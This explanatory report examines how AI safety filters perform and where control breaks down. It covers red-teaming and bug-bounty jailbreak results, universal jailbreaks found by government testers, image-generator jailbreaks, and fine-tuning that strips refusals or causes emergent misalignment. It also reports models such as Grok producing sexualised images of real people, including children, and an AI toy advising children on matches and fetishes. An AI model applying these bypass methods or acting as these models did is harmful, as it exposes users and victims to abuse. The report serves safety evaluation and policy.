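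*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes such a filter with only 12.6 million parameters, which reads the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On one standard test it had an F1 score of 83.5%, against 81.9% for WildGuard, a separate filter more than 500 times its size. On another test it scored 82.7% and WildGuard 84.4%. It reached 99% on a third, but the researchers had left the jailbreaks out of that test, and they have not yet tested the filter against people trying to defeat it. These results are good evidence that filters of this kind can need little compute, but they are not yet evidence that such filters close the gap that Ball and colleagues found.

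Nobody has proved that filters inspecting a model's internal numbers work reliably either, and Glukhov and colleagues expected in 2023 that guarantees would be hard to establish. Only someone who runs the model can use such a filter. A shop that rents a model through an API normally gets back only text, so it has to depend on the developer for this kind of filtering.

### What a regulator can conclude

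A regulator has good reason to distrust a company that promises a perfect filter for a general-purpose chatbot. The company could keep that promise for a fixed menu of answers or a definite list of banned phrases, but not for every rule about what a text means or what it will cause. A law that requires a filter never to misjudge a text's meaning or effects may therefore require something impossible. Amer and colleagues recommend instead setting a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker, and naming who reviews the mistakes. For example, a rule could allow one prohibited answer per million ordinary requests and set a separate limit for tests by skilled attackers.

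They also want policymakers to consider the harm a restriction might cause. A filter that blocks all discussion of a poison could stop a parent from recognising the symptoms of poisoning. A very low rate of prohibited output therefore does not show that a filter makes people safer.

Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to a model's internals, including its weights. This is reasonable if the auditors must rule out hidden behaviour in a model they don't trust. Tests without this access can still measure how often a filter fails on ordinary requests and known attacks, which is often what a regulator needs to know.

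The theorems don't excuse a developer whose filter fails in an ordinary way. If a chatbot gives bomb-making instructions to someone who plainly asks for them, recognizing the request didn't require solving a time-lock puzzle. Amer and colleagues call it a "moral failure" to avoid responsibility either by promising perfection or by arguing that it is impossible. A company that cites these proofs after an incident should have to show that its filter faced the kind of case the proofs cover.

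## How well do the best safeguards hold now?

The proofs don't establish how often a real filter fails, but red teaming can help measure this. Results in 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on the subject. Skilled attackers needed dozens of hours to get past the best filters against weapons questions, while a slightly altered joke was enough to get images of sexual violence out of ChatGPT.

### A filter trained from written rules

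In January 2025 Anthropic described a way to build filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The method starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited subjects in ordinary English. (Claude's Constitution, which guides the model itself, is a different document.) The version for chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as a permitted subject and purifying restricted chemicals as a prohibited one.

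A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers on every listed subject. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known kinds of jailbreak, and another model generates new attacks. The researchers mix in harmless conversations and train two classifiers on the result, one to check the request and one to check the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate gets too high. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

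Anthropic tested an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. The reward was up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question about a subject. About 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons. They spent roughly 4,700 hours on it (the estimate ranges from about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports had more than six answers that met that standard, but none had more than five answers in full detail.

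One reported attack seemed to succeed completely. The classifier had triggered correctly, but a programming error then let through up to 128 more tokens.

This early filter refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which should make it hard to beat but would have made it useless in a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, aimed only at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% with the filter.

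The 86% applies only to strong jailbreaks, because the researchers had first discarded every attempt that failed on a model with no safety training. It doesn't mean that most jailbreaks work on an unfiltered model. In a random sample of what the human testers had typed, the early filter cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%. In both comparisons, the filter stopped roughly 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and this reduction is more informative than either starting figure.

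In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the filter for a week. Four people got past all eight levels of questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### Cheaper filters, and probably stronger ones

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared an older design of this kind with three newer ones, the last being the two-stage filter that uses some of Claude's internal numbers. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack drew answers with at least half the usual detail to more than five of eight questions.

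| Filter | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using Claude's internal numbers | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

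The clearest improvement is in efficiency, since the last filter needs about a thirtieth of the computing power of the first. It is less certain that the last filter is also stronger. If it were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found 8 weaknesses in the three newer filters combined over 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the older rate and unlikely to be luck. But both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't, because each tester made many of them.

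The results are less consistent when measured by the time attackers needed. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the older design, which they said took an average of 27 hours each. They found one for the second filter, which took 100 hours. Bounty hunters found none for the third, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers then spent 1,736 hours on the fourth filter without finding a universal jailbreak, but this result should be treated with caution because the bounty hunters had missed one in the third.

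The tricks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions. Under two attacks similar to those that had beaten the older design, it scored 49% and 32%. A forbidden answer obtained this way may well be wrong, and a beginner wouldn't know. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

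### What the British government's testers found

Anthropic ran these tests on its own filters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models from several companies since November 2023. When it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

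AISI's experts took much longer to jailbreak some systems than others. For one model, an expert needed only ten minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak and get answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

This fortyfold increase compares only two models, too few to show a rate of progress. AISI doesn't name them, and they may come from different companies. It also found that some very recent models fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. The difference between ten minutes and seven hours may therefore depend as much on who made each model as on when they made it.

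More capable models were not generally safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. In AISI's view, resistance depended on how much work the company had put into its defences and which of its products it chose to defend. The tests cover models released up to October 2025, so they can't show how current models perform.

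Later tests by others found similar differences between companies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to write persuasively on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak, so it had hardly any safeguard on those topics.

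### Why filters get worse with age

Developers train a classifier on the attacks they know about at the time. People then see what it blocks and try something else, so the requests it receives become less like the ones it was trained on. For example, further testing of Anthropic's older classifier design uncovered two kinds of attack that could get past it, and the company had to change what text the classifier takes as input, as well as retrain it.

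*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied this drift using ten months of dated prompts, some harmless and some jailbreaks. People labelled only the first month's prompts. After that, the researchers kept retraining their detector on later prompts, using the detector's own classifications as labels. It did as well as a detector trained on correct labels for the whole period.

Training a detector on its own labels can work because most new jailbreaks are variations on old ones. If the detector recognises a variation by its familiar parts, it can learn the unfamiliar parts too, which prepares it for the next variation. But if a jailbreak is completely new, the detector may label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

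The researchers therefore added a second method, which tests what a prompt does. A jailbreak often consists of a reusable template with a harmful request inside. The method separates the two and checks whether the template can get a model to answer other harmful requests. If so, the template counts as a jailbreak, however unfamiliar it looks. Alongside automatic retraining, a developer needs either a method like this or people who keep looking for new attacks.

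A filter can also fall behind when a developer upgrades the model it protects, even if the attacks don't change. AISI points out that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands disguised requests that an older, weaker filter can't read.

### Pictures

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, had got ChatGPT to make violent and sexually explicit images. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) gives the version as GPT-5.4. The researchers had slightly altered a prompt that many people were already sharing as a joke. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* describes pictures of sexual abuse and torture. The company says its request was open-ended and hadn't asked for those subjects.

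OpenAI said it had added safeguards to block such requests. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), the researchers replied that the requests still worked with small changes to the wording. Mindgard repeated this in July after a follow-up audit. It suspected that OpenAI had put a simple classifier in front of the model without changing the model's own tendencies. Mindgard can't see inside OpenAI's systems, so this is a guess, but a repair that fails after a small change of wording is narrow. ChatGPT's first role-play jailbreak had survived OpenAI's repairs in a similar way more than three years earlier.

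Mindgard also sells this kind of testing, so it gains from alarming results, and its account omits the number of failed attempts. Mindgard found that the same prompt worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and showed the prompt to reporters. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when the reporters tried it, although a video showed it working for the researchers that weekend. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If so, both accounts are right, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many of Mindgard's attempts failed.

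By October, researchers had got nude images out of recent image generators from both OpenAI and Google, Ars Technica reported. According to gen-ai.news' summary of the report, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), the method worked fairly consistently, and neither company had yet said in detail what it would do. Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, wrote for the Swiss news site Watson that the newer models were reportedly even more vulnerable than the older ones. This would fit AISI's finding that capability and resistance don't rise together.

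OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safeguards built on the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. But the new version also accepts sketches, templates and shared prompts, each of which adds to what the safeguards have to check.

Safeguards against fake election pictures have also improved little. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated disinformation tests from the spring on six image generators and found that only one company had made real safety improvements. This result should be read differently from Mindgard's, because fake election pictures are often lawful and some companies may have decided to allow more of them. Counting pictures can't show whether a safeguard failed or the company chose to relax it.

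### Why weapons questions get better filters

AISI found safeguards against biological misuse much harder to get past than safeguards on other subjects. One reason is that companies have worked harder on them, because the possible harm is so great. Another is that few people have an innocent need for detailed instructions on making a biological weapon, so a developer can set a strict threshold without annoying most users. Being as strict about nudity and insults would block a lot of lawful material, because they turn up in art, medicine, news and ordinary arguments.

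A filter against weapons also has an easier job in one respect, because it can fail several times and still prevent the harm. Suppose a project needs N separate answers, and an attacker gets each one in full with probability q. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting them all is

q^N

With q = 0.6, which is about what the best attacker achieved in Anthropic's first bounty programme, and N = 20, this is roughly 1 in 27,000. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model to argue that their filter could reduce the danger by several orders of magnitude. They call it only an illustration, and it favours the filter, since real steps vary in difficulty and an attacker can try again or look up a missing answer in a textbook. Even so, a filter is more effective when an attacker needs many answers. This doesn't help with pictures, because a fabricated nude of a classmate has an N of 1, so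 a single failure does all the harm.

Filters for these narrow subjects now wrongly refuse few requests on average. When Sharma and colleagues extended their improved method from chemical weapons to all four kinds, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% of real traffic. The last filter in the table refuses only 0.05%, though scientists are refused more often than such averages suggest, as with Claude Fable 5. Neither paper tests whether the method would make as few wrongful refusals when applied to hate speech or sexual images, where even people often disagree about what to block.

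### What an hour of effort is worth

Since testers keep finding ways past every system, the effort they need is a more useful measure of strength than whether they succeed. For questions about weapons, that effort has risen from minutes for a badly defended model to tens of hours for the best filters. AISI's seven hours and the bounty hunters' thirty aren't directly comparable, because the testers, questions and standards of success differed. There is no sign of a similar rise for images.

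The time needed to find a jailbreak can also be a misleading measure of a filter's strength, because only the first attacker has to spend it. If a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and a thousand people copy it before the developer repairs the filter, the effort averages less than two minutes per person. A strong filter with slow repairs may therefore give less protection than a weaker one whose developer watches the forums where jailbreaks are shared and responds within a day. Mindgard's experience with ChatGPT suggests that repairs must also cover more than the exact wording people reported.

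A copied jailbreak helps some users more than others. Someone with no scientific training who uses one to ask about weapons still can't tell whether the answers are right, and AISI warns that its success rates don't measure whether a novice could use the information. Anthropic told its paid testers which of their answers had passed, feedback a real attacker wouldn't get. By contrast, someone who wants a sexual picture can see whether the attempt worked. The ChatGPT prompt was already popular before Mindgard modified it, so ordinary users could have got the same result by changing a word or two.

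AISI mainly hopes that imperfect safeguards will give governments and companies time to prepare. If the best-defended models are the first to gain a dangerous ability, there will be a delay before someone offers the same ability cheaply and without protection. This hope is sensible for biological weapons, because governments and companies could use the time to detect outbreaks or check who orders dangerous materials. The delay would do much less for people at risk from fabricated nude pictures, because other tools for making them have been freely available since 2022.

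## What changes when a model runs inside someone else's product or on someone else's computer?

ChatGPT's image safeguards failed on OpenAI's own servers, where OpenAI could at least try to fix them and ban people who misused ChatGPT. Developers give up some of this control when they rent a model to another company through an API, more when they let that company train the model further, and nearly all of it when they publish the weights.

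### An app in the middle

When something goes wrong in a deployer's product, it can be hard to establish even whose model was involved, as a lawsuit in California shows.

In March 2026 three plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them still minors, sued xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed by Lieff Cabraser, one of their law firms, a friend of one plaintiff turned ordinary photographs of the girls into sexual images and traded them online for images of other children. Police arrested him in late December 2025. They told one girl's mother that he had used a phone app that gave him access to xAI's technology.

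The plaintiffs allege that the app had bought access to Grok and that xAI's own servers therefore made every picture. They argue from this that xAI itself possessed and distributed the images. They allege the app's access "on information and belief", which is how American lawyers mark something they believe but can't yet prove. They also cite xAI's announcement, on 28 January 2026, of an image and video API with several named customers. That was about a month after the arrest, so it doesn't show that this app had access in 2025, though xAI may have sold access in other ways before the announcement.

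In July the plaintiffs amended the same lawsuit to add Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR story on Michigan Public, quotes the new allegation that the app on the man's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". One app can use several models, so both this allegation and the original claim about Grok could be true.

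How much control the developer had over the pictures depends on which model the app used. If xAI's servers made them, xAI could have checked each one with a filter, kept records and cut off the app. If the app's makers ran a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI could have done none of this and could have influenced the pictures only through its choices before release. The girls couldn't have told from the pictures which company to sue.

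The amendment also added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, who allege that men they or their classmates knew made the images with Grok itself. The Wyoming plaintiff says her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. xAI allegedly reported him once, in February 2026, without the images or the network address that would have helped the police find him, and then ignored repeated requests for the address. The company, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Lieff Cabraser says NCMEC had found by early 2026 that the police could not use 90% of xAI's reports because they lacked information about the user.

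If these allegations are true, the worst failure of control in the case happened on the route where the developer had the most control. xAI had the user's requests, the pictures and his network address. A deployer in the middle can make it harder for a developer to help the police, but the developer may not help even without one.

The claims in the amended suit are still allegations. The suit proposes two nationwide classes, one against each company, of people whose childhood photographs were altered with Grok or with an app built on Stability AI's models. It is separate from a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that a California judge refused in September to pause the women's case or move it to Texas.

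### Cutting off a deployer

A developer's strongest power over a deployer is to stop serving it. OpenAI did this in November 2025 to FoloToy, a Singapore company that sold an AI teddy bear called Kumma. Researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had found that the bear would explain sexual fetishes at length and tell children where to find matches and how to light them. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had suspended the company "for violating our policies".

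The bear ran by default on GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which FoloToy chose to put in a toy for small children. An explanation of a fetish might be acceptable in a chat between adults, so OpenAI couldn't have judged these answers properly without knowing who was listening. OpenAI acted only after outsiders had bought the toy and talked to it.

The suspension was apparently short. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, carried out what it called a "full week" of review, and put the bear back on sale. Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that customers could again choose OpenAI models for it, now including the newer GPT-5.1 series. Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. If it had, OpenAI got a deployer to change models and strengthen its filters within about two weeks, which is quite a good result.

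But Kumma's owners could also choose a model from Mistral, a French developer. When PIRG tested the bear with that model, it gave advice about knives, pills and matches. A permanent ban from OpenAI would not have made the toy safe, because FoloToy could have used another supplier's model, including one with downloadable weights.

Cutting off a customer doesn't work well against people using someone else's account. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and in December 2024 it sued a group that had stolen access from Azure customers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' credentials left exposed online, altered what the service would do, and resold access with instructions for making prohibited content. The buyers used it to make fake intimate images of celebrities,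 among other things.

The thieves used stolen credentials, so their requests looked to Microsoft like those of paying customers. Closing the accounts would have punished the customers, and replacing the credentials would have stopped the thieves only until another customer left some exposed. So Microsoft went to court. A federal judge in Virginia let it seize a website central to the operation, and some suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accused of building or running the tools. Legal action took a large company's legal department several months, so it can't replace a filter, but it reached people whom an account ban would barely have inconvenienced.

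### Losing refusals by accident

Some developers let deployers fine-tune a rented model, for example to answer in a company's style or to learn its product names. The developer still runs the model, but the deployer now influences its trained behavior as well as its instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the deployer doesn't intend it to.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a chatbot's refusals. They fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary questions and helpful answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the requests, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning. For Meta's Llama 2, the share rose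 from 0.3% to 16.1%. When the researchers deliberately used harmful examples, ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, for under 20 cents.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, offers a good explanation. The researchers compared safety-trained models with the same models before that training and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens of their answers to harmful requests. Safety training had taught the models to begin with a refusal, and the rest followed almost automatically.

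Suppose a model starts its answer to a certain harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, and always continues the way it started. It then complies 1 time in 100. If fine-tuning on cheerful, helpful answers lowers the share of refusals to 80%, the model complies 1 time in 5, though nothing else about it has changed. The researchers found that fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer the most. When they penalised large changes to these probabilities during fine-tuning, the models kept more of their refusals and still learned the new task.

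Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects outside its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of supplying insecure computer code without mentioning the security holes. The resulting model praised violence or gave malicious advice in about 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class, so the implied intention seems to have mattered more than the code itself. A developer that screens a deployer's training data for forbidden subjects might therefore approve a dataset that makes the model behave harmfully.

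Newer models also have this problem. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single request could remove much of the safety training from fifteen open-weight models. The attack was deliberate, but it shows how little further training can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards.

A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can mix refusals into the deployer's examples, which Qi and colleagues found partly restored the original behaviour. It can also test the finished model before switching it on, and keep its filters running whatever the model has learned. When a model is downloaded, these precautions are up to whoever does the fine-tuning. A small company that trains an open-weight model on its customer-service emails may not know that it should check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

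### Stable Diffusion 2.0

People who download a model can delete its filter, as they did with the first Stable Diffusion, and the developer has no accounts to ban. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI therefore tried to build a safeguard into the model itself by removing sexual images from the training data.

Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, explained the reason to users on the chat service Discord. The Verge reported that month that he wrote you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model". A model trained on both can combine them, so the developer had to remove one or the other. Removing sexual images limited most users much less than removing all images of children, which would have made the model useless for family pictures, school scenes and most crowds.

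The lawyers in the current class action make a similar but broader argument in the March complaint. They write that a model that can make sexual images of adults "cannot be prevented" from making them of minors. This is close to true for downloaded weights, but too strong for a model on the developer's own servers, where a filter can block individual pictures.

To find the sexual images, Stability AI used a classifier that gave each picture a score, s, between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Version 2.0 learned only from pictures with

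s < 0.1

so the company discarded anything that the classifier thought even slightly suspicious. This threw out a great many innocent pictures of people. False positives in a training filter don't block anyone's request, but they leave the model with less to learn from, and users complained that version 2.0 was bad at drawing people. Others objected on principle. One user called the change "censorship".

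Stability AI released version 2.1 two weeks later. It had trained the model further on data filtered with a much looser limit, s < 0.98, which removed only pictures that the classifier scored as almost certain to be adult content. The company said the original filter had removed too many pictures of people and the new one still removed adult content.

In July the plaintiffs alleged that Stability AI had given up its stronger restrictions because they made the model unpopular. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that they say the change fed a market in "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Their lawyer Annika Martin told NPR that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in". Stability AI answered that it had robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety wasn't a top priority was "categorically wrong".

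Stability AI loosened the filter soon after users complained, which supports the plaintiffs on one point but doesn't settle the company's motive. A filter that stops a model from drawing people properly is defective, and a sensible developer would want to fix it. But the company could have looked for a more accurate classifier, or had people check the doubtful pictures, before moving the limit so far.

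A group called Unstable Diffusion tried to put back what Stability AI had removed. In December 2022 it began raising money on Kickstarter to train a new version on adult images, but Kickstarter suspended the campaign, TechCrunch reported. Many other users kept using version 1.5, which they already had.

Users can also teach an image model nudity again fairly easily, because adult pictures are plentiful and training a LoRA takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. This kind of filtering is likely to last longer when the missing material is hard to get or takes a lot of training to learn.

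### Leaving knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested this with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Language models normally pick up such knowledge from scientific papers and textbooks in their training data. The researchers wanted to know how hard it would be to add it to a model that had never learned it.

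The team filtered the data in two steps. A program first searched every document for terms connected with dangerous biology, which is quick but also picks out many harmless documents. A small classifier then selected which of the documents with enough of these terms to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

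The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, but about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The tenfold advantage over later safeguards is based on this result.

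The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training data, but they equal roughly 2,000 books on a specialised subject. A government laboratory could find, prepare and pay to train on that much text without much trouble, while one person acting alone would find it much harder. So the safeguard is useful mainly against people with limited money and skill, who are also most likely to need a chatbot's help.

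A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers put relevant passages into the input, their models could answer questions about them. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages by itself, so a deployer who adds one may undo part of the developer's filtering without changing the weights. The results come from fairly small models and multiple-choice tests, which measure whether a model knows facts, not whether it could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

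Later work has made the filtering more precise. Removing a whole document also removes its harmless text, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to related abilities such as biology. The method also worked better on larger models, and their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

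*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) deals with the dangerous documents that a filter misses. During training, the method sends what the model learns from known dangerous text into a reserved part of the network, which the developer erases at the end. What the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text tends to end up there too. The researchers used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after a standard method for making a finished model forget. The model had only 254 million parameters, so it is not yet clear whether the method works equally well on a commercial one.

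All of these methods remove the knowledge for every user. A vaccine researcher might ask the developer to lift a filter on a rented model, but if the knowledge itself has been removed, she would need a different model.

### Should developers publish weights at all?

There are good reasons to publish model weights. Outsiders can look for faults, as Rando and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion's filter, and researchers could not run most of the experiments on fine-tuning and training data if they could reach a model only through an API. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that open release spreads the power to decide what a model may say beyond a handful of companies.

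Privacy is another reason. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. AI Dungeon players whose private stories ended up on 4chan would have been safer running a model at home. The developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model, which protects those users as well as people like the man in the Tennessee case.

Deployers also benefit from competition, because a company that depends on an API can lose its product if the developer raises its prices, changes the model or objects to its customers. Latitude rushed out AI Dungeon's filter because it feared this. With downloaded weights, it could have developed the filter without rushing, but it might also have taken much longer to act on the stories involving children.

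The main argument against publishing a model is that its developer can't recall it if someone later finds a dangerous ability in it. Before publishing, the developer therefore has to predict what the model will be able to do over the following years, as strangers retrain it and other tools improve.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in 2025, to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks. The resulting model was less capable than o3, which OpenAI already offered on its own servers, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models from other developers. OpenAI took this as support for the release. Other developers should run the same kind of test before release, because they learn little about what people will be running a year later if they test only the original version.

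However, this reasoning compares each model with what is already available, and each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. A series of models could therefore each add only a little risk but together add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, but they found in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to make it properly for most kinds of misuse.

The balance also depends on what the model produces. Developers can remove a narrow body of knowledge from a text model that helps with biology and leave nearly everything that ordinary users want. An image generator that can edit photographs of real people is able to fake a nude largely because it has learned what bodies look like, which also makes it good at drawing people. Stability AI discovered in 2022 how hard it was to remove the first ability and keep the second. Developers of such image generators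 have a much stronger case for keeping the most realistic versions on their own servers, where a filter can at least check each picture before anyone receives it.

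## What did the Grok image scandal show about control?

Elon Musk's company xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it could check each picture before anyone received it. In the winter of 2025–26, people still used Grok on an enormous scale to make pictures that undressed strangers, including children. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this because Grok posted many of the pictures publicly on X (formerly Twitter), which belongs to the same company.

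### From Spicy Mode to the January restrictions

xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and videos in August 2025. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) blames this mode for the later flood of sexual deepfakes, but the flood came about four months afterwards. A second feature fits the timing better. In December Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit any picture posted there with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) reports that use of the feature exploded on 29 December, shortly after the announcement.

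Users no longer had to save a stranger's photograph and upload it to another service. An Ohio woman, one of the people now suing xAI, posted a photograph of herself on 1 January. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, she says Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days.

Musk joined in after someone used Grok to put a bikini on the actor Ben Affleck in a well-known picture. He asked Grok to replace Affleck's head with his own and called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Musk consented to the picture of himself, but he was also advertising the feature to a huge audience. When journalists reported that people were using Grok to edit pictures of children in the same way, he warned that anyone who made illegal content with it would face the same consequences as if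 they had uploaded it.

On 9 January 2026 X said that only paying users could edit images with Grok, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers still could. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood.

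Fortune (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, soon found users getting round the ban through Grok's own website or its image and video tool, Grok Imagine. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* adds that users could still undress men in images. The company may have restricted the Grok account on X but left the website unfiltered, because Ofcom (2026) described X's new measures at the time as applying to that account.

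### Three million pictures

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from about 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised pictures of photorealistic people. Another AI-assisted check, followed by human review, found 101 sexualised pictures of people who were clearly under 18. Scaled up to all 4.6 million pictures, these counts give estimates of three million sexualised pictures and 23,000 sexualised pictures of children.

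The sampling error follows from these counts. If a share p of a random sample of n pictures has some feature, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the sexualised pictures, p is 0.65 and the margin is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 pictures either way. For the pictures of children, p is 0.005, so the margin is much larger relative to the estimate. The true number of these probably lies between 19,000 and 28,000.

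Mistakes by the AI tool add far more uncertainty to the larger estimate. The group gives the tool an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, P, the share of flagged pictures that really are sexualised, with recall, R, the share of sexualised pictures that the tool flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

true number = number flagged × P / R

If precision (P) and recall (R) are equal, the false alarms and misses cancel out and the estimate of three million stands. But a tool with no false alarms that misses nearly a tenth of sexualised pictures could have the same F1 score, and the true number would then be 3.3 million. If the tool instead misses none, but nearly a tenth of the pictures it flags are false alarms, the true number would be 2.7 million. People checked the pictures of children by hand and counted only clear cases, so the estimate for children is more likely to be too low than too high.

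The group's definition matters even more than these errors. It counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or in a sexual pose. The group also didn't see the requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell who had consented, which photographs were already revealing and which people were invented. Three million is therefore not the number of victims or illegal pictures. It is a better guide to how many pictures X could have stopped with its rule of 14 January, which also concerned revealing clothing but covered only edited pictures of real people.

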